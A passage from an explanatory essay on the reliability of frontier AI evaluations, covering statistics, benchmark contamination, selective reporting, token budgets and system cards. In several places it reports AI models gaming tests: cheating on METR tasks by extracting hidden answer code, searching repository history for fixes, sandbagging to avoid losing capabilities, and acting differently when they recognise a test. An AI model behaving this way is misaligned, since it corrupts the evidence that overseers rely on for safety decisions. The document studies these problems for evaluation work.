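More testing can reduce both risks. When a developer can run only 30 attempts, it has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger, and statistics cannot settle that. False alarms cost the developer money and keep a useful tool from people who would have used it well. A missed danger may harm people who had no part in the decision. Someone who expects a catastrophe should tolerate many false alarms, while someone who expects limited harm and large medical benefits should tolerate fewer. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk.

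The usual statistical settings tolerate missing a real difference more than finding a false one, so evaluators are not fully neutral even when they follow the good practice of reporting the interval and leaving the choice to others. Miller's examples use a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. Those settings suit research in which false discoveries are the main worry. In a safety test that starts by assuming the model is harmless, they would mean accepting a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model to keep false alarms at 5%.

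A developer can reverse the burden of proof by adding safeguards unless the top of the interval is below the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, 30 failures in a row would not be enough to forgo them, but 59 would. Anthropic took a similarly precautionary approach to Mythos 5.1 on biological weapons, although the text of the card gives no interval for the virology score that only just passed the company's threshold. Caution also has drawbacks, and in cybersecurity Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

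### Success on average and success every time

Even a precise average doesn't show how consistent a model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time, though both could average 70%. Users of the first can learn which tasks to give to a person instead. If the second has a 70% chance on every task, it has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which is a problem for a company that needs an agent to issue refunds correctly every time. It also has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, which may be all an attacker needs.

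The comment draws on a study by the same group, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds. A task counts as 1 if the model always or never solves it, 0.16 if the model solves it 70% of the time, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. Four readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early preprint, and the published version corrects it.

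Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score combined consistency with measures of how well a model copes with faults and reworded instructions, and of how well it can judge whether it has succeeded. This score improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose substantially.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose developers have since released more capable models. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science suggest that newer models are fairly consistent on many difficult tasks. But a model that solves a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of solving it five times in a row. Princeton wants evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of each task, as well as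 the average. Anthropic already averages most of its capability scores over five trials, so it could publish the variation for those scores without running more tests.

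## Public test questions and secret ones

An error bar accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers reach the model through its training data or through browsing during the test. A model that learned the answers in training can get a high score with a narrow error bar and still fail on similar problems.

Publishing a test makes contamination more likely, but it lets anyone rerun the test and check the questions and answer key for mistakes. Keeping the questions secret reduces that risk, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them, because they cannot check whether the questions are good or whether a developer saw them early.

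### How answers reach a model

Developers train models on vast amounts of text and code from the internet, including benchmark questions and discussions of them, so contamination can happen unintentionally. Developers also prepare for tests. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, points out that the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K come with practice problems that make excellent training material, and that a developer who does not track those benchmarks has good reason to train on them. He adds that nobody discloses which public benchmarks they tuned their models against.

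Agents can also find answers during the test. Lambert mentions an open model that searched a project's version history for the later fix in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for runs of words from the test. This misses paraphrases, and for most frontier models only the developer can do it, because the training data is secret. Outsiders can instead change the numbers in a mathematics problem and see whether the score drops, or ask the model to recite the test. Another clue comes from reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for right answers. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random. Lambert thinks only contamination can explain this, though random rewards might also strengthen a useful habit the model already had.

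Another check is to compare old questions with new ones. ExploitBench is a hacking benchmark based on old software flaws. OpenAI worried that models might have learned about those flaws, so it built a second version from 20 flaws in Google's Chrome browser from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain only part of the drop. Some of the new flaws may not allow the required attack, and a limit on the number of steps lowered Sol's score (it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits).

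### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a patch that passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI published a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and AI developers soon quoted scores on it at most major launches.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Each problem makes the other worse, because when a hidden test requires a detail that the task description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that only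 writes good code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the Django project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced the exact change from only a task's identification number.

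This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how much their scores were inflated, because OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model remembered or estimate how many points this added. The tasks are public, so anyone who doubts the finding can check it by questioning the models.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The paper reported that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

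### Publishing the best of ten

A company can inflate a score even if no test questions have leaked, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. That result is likely to be partly luck. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets its own random set of 100 questions, the highest score will be about 77% on average.

The usual error bar does not account for this. The whole 95% interval has about a 3% chance of lying above the true rate for a single variant, and a 25% chance for the best of ten. A competitor with a single, better model whose true rate is 73% would usually rank lower. If the winner were retested on 100 new questions, its score would fall back to 70% on average. Publishing all ten scores would let readers correct for the selection.

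Milder versions of this are common. Each score in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra is the highest from any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI discloses this, and more effort often improves a model's answers, but luck will have slightly raised some of those scores.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard from the organisation LMArena, has no answer key to leak. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were testing many private variants on the site and publishing only their preferred variant's score. It traced 27 variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google.

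How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

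The researchers also tried it on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the error bars for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the best of several entries.

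LMArena is right that new votes remove luck, but they don't remove a real advantage with Arena voters, and a company can use private tests to find the variant those voters like most. In April 2025, for example, Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model, based on what it called an "experimental chat version". According to the news site The Decoder, that version fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of its answers. The version that people could download did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

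Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name of its entry, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule expressly barred customised models. But readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the downloadable version and changed its policy.

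Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish the score of every variant permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 votes cast after the release. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, but a company could still test ten variants without any label. Publishing the number of variants next to each score would take very little work and give readers much more information.

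Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena depends on AI companies to supply models.

### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret, from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its main funder, OpenAI. It disclosed the funding soon afterwards, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a record score on FrontierMath.

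Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

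Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not. Outsiders could not check this, and for a while neither could Epoch. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it without a test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Even a company that keeps its word about training can benefit from access, by using the problems to choose between model variants or adjust its harness.

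Epoch promised to tell future contributors and the public from the outset about funding and data access. It also planned to give OpenAI the questions for the 50 extra problems but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this fell well short of a real holdout, because OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He had a point, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them.

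For Tier 4, a later set of 48 even harder problems, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems from OpenAI. If OpenAI's access gave a model an unfair advantage, the model should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

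These results are reassuring about Tier 4, but the check can only detect large effects. Epoch had held back the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so the effect of OpenAI's access on scores there could have been anywhere from about −5 to 25 points. In a borderline case of contamination from the same tests, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known the paper existed.

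Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Many mathematicians would gladly have looked for those errors if they could have seen the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 338 remaining problems, twelve of them public, and says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the set.

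In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which works out to 40 of its 41 private problems. Within days the model solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

Epoch's next benchmark has no secret answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Anyone can read the questions, and there were no answers to leak. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Every model gets the same $300 budget per problem. The results cover all 68 problems, whereas companies announce the famous problems their models solve but not the ones they fail, which Adamczewski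 and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

This protection weakens as people and AI systems publish solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page showed 17 solved problems by 29 October, so Epoch now has to compare the date of each solution with the date when a model's training data ends. The approach also needs problems whose answers a computer can check without an answer key, and few subjects outside mathematics and programming have those.

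### Ways to combine openness and secrecy

Most test owners need some secrecy, and they have several ways to limit how much trust it requires.

| Design | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully public test | Questions, answers and scores | The model did not learn the answers |
| Held-out portion | The public questions, and any gap between the two scores | The secret questions are sound, similar to the public ones and unseen |
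| Regularly renewed questions | Each old set, once it is public | Nobody leaked the new set, and it is about as hard as the last |
| Published hash | The questions did not change after the owner sealed them | Nobody saw them early, and the owner did not seal several sets |
| Neutral host | The rules and the published results | The host is competent, secure and independent |

A held-out portion is the cheapest option, but as FrontierMath showed, a small one cannot detect a modest advantage. Renewal protects better against contamination, but it costs more because experts have to keep writing questions, and it makes scores harder to compare over time. First Proof, a series of research-level mathematics problems, released its second batch of ten in June 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven right. With so few problems,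 a better score on the next batch could easily come from luck or easier problems.

A hash is a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different code, and nobody can realistically create another file with the same code. The test's owner publishes the hash before testing begins and the questions afterwards, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions haven't changed. If the questions are short enough to guess, the owner should add random text to the file before calculating the hash, or people could test their guesses against it. But an owner could publish hashes for ten sets of questions and later reveal only the set with the most convenient result. Publishing every hash in one place, with a promise to reveal every set of questions, would prevent that.

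All of the secret designs have a weakness when the model is closed, because testing it usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Singh and colleagues point out that a company serving its own model to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the model receives. A secret test may therefore be less secret after its first use. The tester can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions. The tester can also run the model on a machine the developer does not control, but then the developer has to trust the tester with its model.

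### NIST's neutral host

NIST, the US standards agency, is trying to become such a host. In July 2026 it published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). Organisations give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, scores every model in the same way and publishes the results with a measure of uncertainty. It treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

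AITE also offers some protection against selective reporting. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST promises to post the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations behind them. A company that entered ten variants would therefore have ten public scores. It could still test all ten privately on similar questions and submit only the best, but NIST would test that variant on new data, so lucky results in the private tests would not raise its public score.

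The programme is very small so far, with three tests: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human DNA and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. The overview lists only one model, an unnamed open-source example from autumn 2025. NIST will accept very few additional tests and models in the programme's first phase. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

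Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score can decline. None of the three tests measures the hacking or biological weapons abilities that matter most in safety frameworks. AITE could become a good example of how to host such tests, but for now it is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a frontier model.

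## Whether a score shows what the model can do

Even a score that is reproducible, precise and free of contamination may not show what a model can do. The test may have stopped the model too early, given it credit for a shortcut, or had little in common with the danger it was supposed to measure. These problems matter most when a developer cites a low score as a reason to release a model.

### From a low score to a release

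The reasoning in release documents usually goes like this:

1. The model scored below the line on a test of a dangerous capability.
2. The test drew out the best the model can do.
3. The test represents the danger.
4. So the model lacks the dangerous capability.
5. So releasing it is acceptable.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model completed 14 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries on OpenAI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for it to break into. OpenAI also let it search for flaws in real, well-protected software, including browsers, for days at a time. It found credible leads but never built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

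That conclusion holds only if the model performed as well as it could on the test, and the same card gives reason to doubt that it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on AISI's own ranges, and performance was still improving at both limits. OpenAI also used large budgets for the search in real software, and attributed the failure to poor judgement about which leads to pursue. That explanation is more informative than a score alone, but it doesn't rule out that a larger budget or a better harness would have helped.

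### How the budget changes the score

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give on a task, and its simplest form is letting the model work for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges, one of which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

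AISI estimates that the company-network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it. According to The Decoder, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why evaluations with small token budgets miss models' successes on the most difficult tasks. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget for its short hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its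 estimate of the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher with the larger budget. Testing an old and a new model with the same small budget can therefore understate how much better the new one is.

Extra inference compute does not always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more of it than evaluators usually allow.

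| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

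The gains on the first two benchmarks differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and on most of the benchmarks a task counted as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but 9.3 when it did not. Giving credit for one right answer among many is more realistic for hacking than for medicine, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack worked, while someone asking for medical advice has no way to pick the right answer out of a dozen.

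### Why a capability score is often a lower bound

A failure only shows that the model did not do the task with that harness and budget. If a task counts as solved from the model's first right answer, the share of tasks solved cannot fall as the token budget grows. If that share is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to say so in their reports. It also recommends giving the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not deter an attacker who can afford to keep trying. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's company-network attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, which works out to at most a billion tokens per success. Whether that is reassuring depends on the price of tokens and the attacker's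 budget.

AISI is trying to work out "minimum informative budgets", the token budgets beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. If evaluators could show that a model's score had levelled off as its budget grew, they would have direct evidence that more tokens would not help, although a different harness still might.

### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's playbook separates three claims that people often support with the same score. Each needs its own kind of test.

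A claim about a model's best capability requires testing with the strongest credible setup, including the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. OpenAI gives the example of compaction, in which the harness condenses the earlier part of a long run so the model can continue without losing track. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's ranges, so a harness without it would have understated the model's ability.

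A controlled comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. METR's time horizons are an example. Such a comparison can show that one model beats another under those conditions, but not that either has reached its limit. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a shared harness for coding agents. That would be convenient, but a harness that a company builds around its own models may suit them better than it suits a competitor's models, so a comparison between companies should include at least one other harness.

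To support a claim about how strong safeguards are, testers need to switch them on and attack them as strongly as the relevant adversary credibly could within a stated budget. If testers try only simple prompts, they can claim only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI adds that an excessive budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but most of this advice would raise the models' measured capabilities and make reassuring claims harder to support. The advice is also demanding, and an evaluator with a small budget may only be able to run a controlled comparison. In that case, the evaluator should avoid writing that the model "cannot" do something.

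### Refusals and broken tasks

OpenAI gave AISI and its US counterpart a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer hacking requests, for the same reason that developers test helpful-only models. Safeguards can also affect scores on ordinary tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Claude Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal, after which the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The score is useful to customers, who will get the same mix of models, but it does not measure what Fable 5 could do alone.

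Broken tasks can distort a score in either direction. A missing file or an unreliable online service makes a task impossible, while an answer file accidentally left where the model can find it makes the task trivial. The best protection is to confirm that someone can solve each task honestly. METR pays skilled people to complete its tasks so that it can measure how long the work takes, and this also provides that confirmation for most of them.

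### Credit for shortcuts

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut rather than by doing the intended work. OpenAI's playbook cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. People then reviewed the successful runs and found that the model had cheated in some of them. Without credit for those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people then flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs before METR settles the scores.

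METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
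| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for ranking models because a model should not gain from cheating. It is the less cautious choice in an argument for release, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so a zero may understate its ability. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Fixing the loophole and running the task again is better than either approach. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

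METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own score did little to support it.

### When a model recognises the test

A model could also score low on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. To do so, it would need a reason and the ability to tell when a low score would help. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed, in scenarios where keeping them served a long-term goal.

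Apollo later put GPT-5.5 in situations where it had a reason to score below 50%. In some of these tests, the model could learn that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in one test and 100% in two others. But in the test where it scored 99.6%, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of samples, compared with none when it had no reason to underperform. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". It may have answered honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

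If only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, then at least 99% were right even among the 48% of samples without written signs that the model recognised the test. So the awareness it expressed cannot account for the good result. The model might still have recognised the test without writing so, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a lack of written signs does not rule this out.

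Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform without detection when told to. This doesn't show that the model tends to do so, but a transcript with no sign of underperformance is now weaker evidence of full effort.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects tests of capability and tests of tendencies differently. Recognising a test does not enable a model to produce a working attack, so the main worry in a capability test is that the model will fail deliberately. In a test of tendencies, a model can pass by behaving well only when it believes it is being watched. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model often recognised them as tests. Apollo found signs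 of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo therefore took little reassurance from the model's low rate of misbehaviour.

More realistic tests can help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, with simulated tools, and compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged 53% fewer actions by Astra as serious misbehaviour. Astra also showed signs of being aware of the test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Awareness expressed in the models' writing therefore does not explain the improvement.

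### Whether the test resembles the danger

Even if a test draws out a model's best performance, the result may be a poor guide to how the model would perform outside the test. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work because they have clear instructions and a computer can grade them. In earlier research, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

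In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model may therefore write excellent research code but be unable to run a research programme, so testing only its code would overstate how close it is to automating AI research.

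Tests can also understate a danger. GPT-5.5 failed to build a complete attack mainly because it chose badly among its leads, and an expert working with it could make those choices better. The failure is good evidence about attacks the model runs alone, which OpenAI's Critical threshold describes, but much weaker evidence about what a skilled criminal could do with its help. Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-5.5, found that it gave significant help to novice and moderately skilled hackers.

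Some people object that strong elicitation exaggerates real-world risk. Few attackers have an expert-built harness and 100 million tokens for each attempt, and real networks have defenders. AISI itself noted that its ranges lack many common defences and start with the attacker already inside the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark with more realistic networks, partly supports the objection. Its agents often missed hidden ways in, gave inconsistent results between runs, triggered traps and left warning signs for defenders. An attacker who succeeds in one of ten attempts may not get that many if the first raises an alarm.

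The point about defences is correct, but it is a reason to build defences into the test. Using a weaker harness instead would offset one error with another of unknown size, so nobody could tell whether the score was too high or too low. The alarm also matters less when an attacker can work in private, for example by looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program.

The point about resources is weaker because AISI's gains came from letting the model run longer, which takes money but little skill. AISI also expects large budgets to become more accessible as token prices fall. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting results across the whole range of budgets. Results at high budgets show what a well-funded group might achieve, while those at low budgets show how easily someone with few resources could misuse the model. A developer can then argue openly about which attackers to plan for,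 instead of settling the question implicitly by choosing a budget.

### From "it lacks the capability" to "release is acceptable"

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison can hold even if the tests understate both models' abilities, as long as they do so about equally. For Claude Opus 5, which was about as capable as Mythos 5 in this area, the company also argued more directly that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. That argument addresses the danger itself better than a benchmark does, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

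When METR judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a low-risk improvement, it listed its assumptions alongside the model's time horizon. One was that OpenAI had not changed the model's design or training incentives in ways that would significantly affect the risk. Stating such assumptions makes the argument easier to challenge, because anyone who learns that one is false knows which conclusion to reconsider.

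A sound argument that a model lacks one dangerous capability is not enough to justify its release, because the model may be dangerous in another way. A high score does not always prevent release either. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity depended on tests of the safeguards, which a capability score could not replace.

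## What developers publish and what they leave out

METR listed the assumptions behind its verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so readers could judge that verdict without repeating any tests. Transparency means giving readers what they need to judge a claim: what the test measured, how the developer ran it, which results would have been worrying, and how the results affected the decision. Reproducibility requires the materials for running the test again, which even a very long report may not supply. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that tests often involve private versions of the model, private harnesses or private questions. Conversely, a developer could publish runnable code without explaining how the score relates to the danger.

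Anthropic published a detailed system card for Claude Mythos 5 and included test results from the UK's AI Security Institute. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that evaluators who depended on public access could not test the model at all. They could therefore check very little of what Anthropic had published about it.

### From the model card to the 200-page report

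In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. Developers of frontier models adopted the idea, often under the name "system card", and added tests of dangerous capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, while the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* treated that length as normal by September and also referred readers to a separate risk report.

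The extra pages help only if readers can find what matters in them. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that the card included a worrying finding from the UK institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula objected that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A checklist of missing information would not have caught this problem, because the card did include the finding.

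### Late and missing reports

In 2025 several developers released important models before publishing any report on their safety. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a first model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had waited because the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

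Google's explanation is weak, because people can misuse a model whether or not its developer calls it experimental. OpenAI's is better in principle, since a weaker model may need less testing, but readers needed some evidence that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the ways that matter. Anthropic later provided that kind of evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 in the model's card.

By late 2026 most large developers published some information about their models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection, covers 28 models from nine developers up to September 2026, including xAI's Grok 4.6 and models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The collection is a sign that publishing model cards has become common, but it can't show how many other models lacked a card or whether each card was published on time. At least one card, OpenAI's for GPT-6.2, has the same date as the model's release.

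### What readers need to interpret a score

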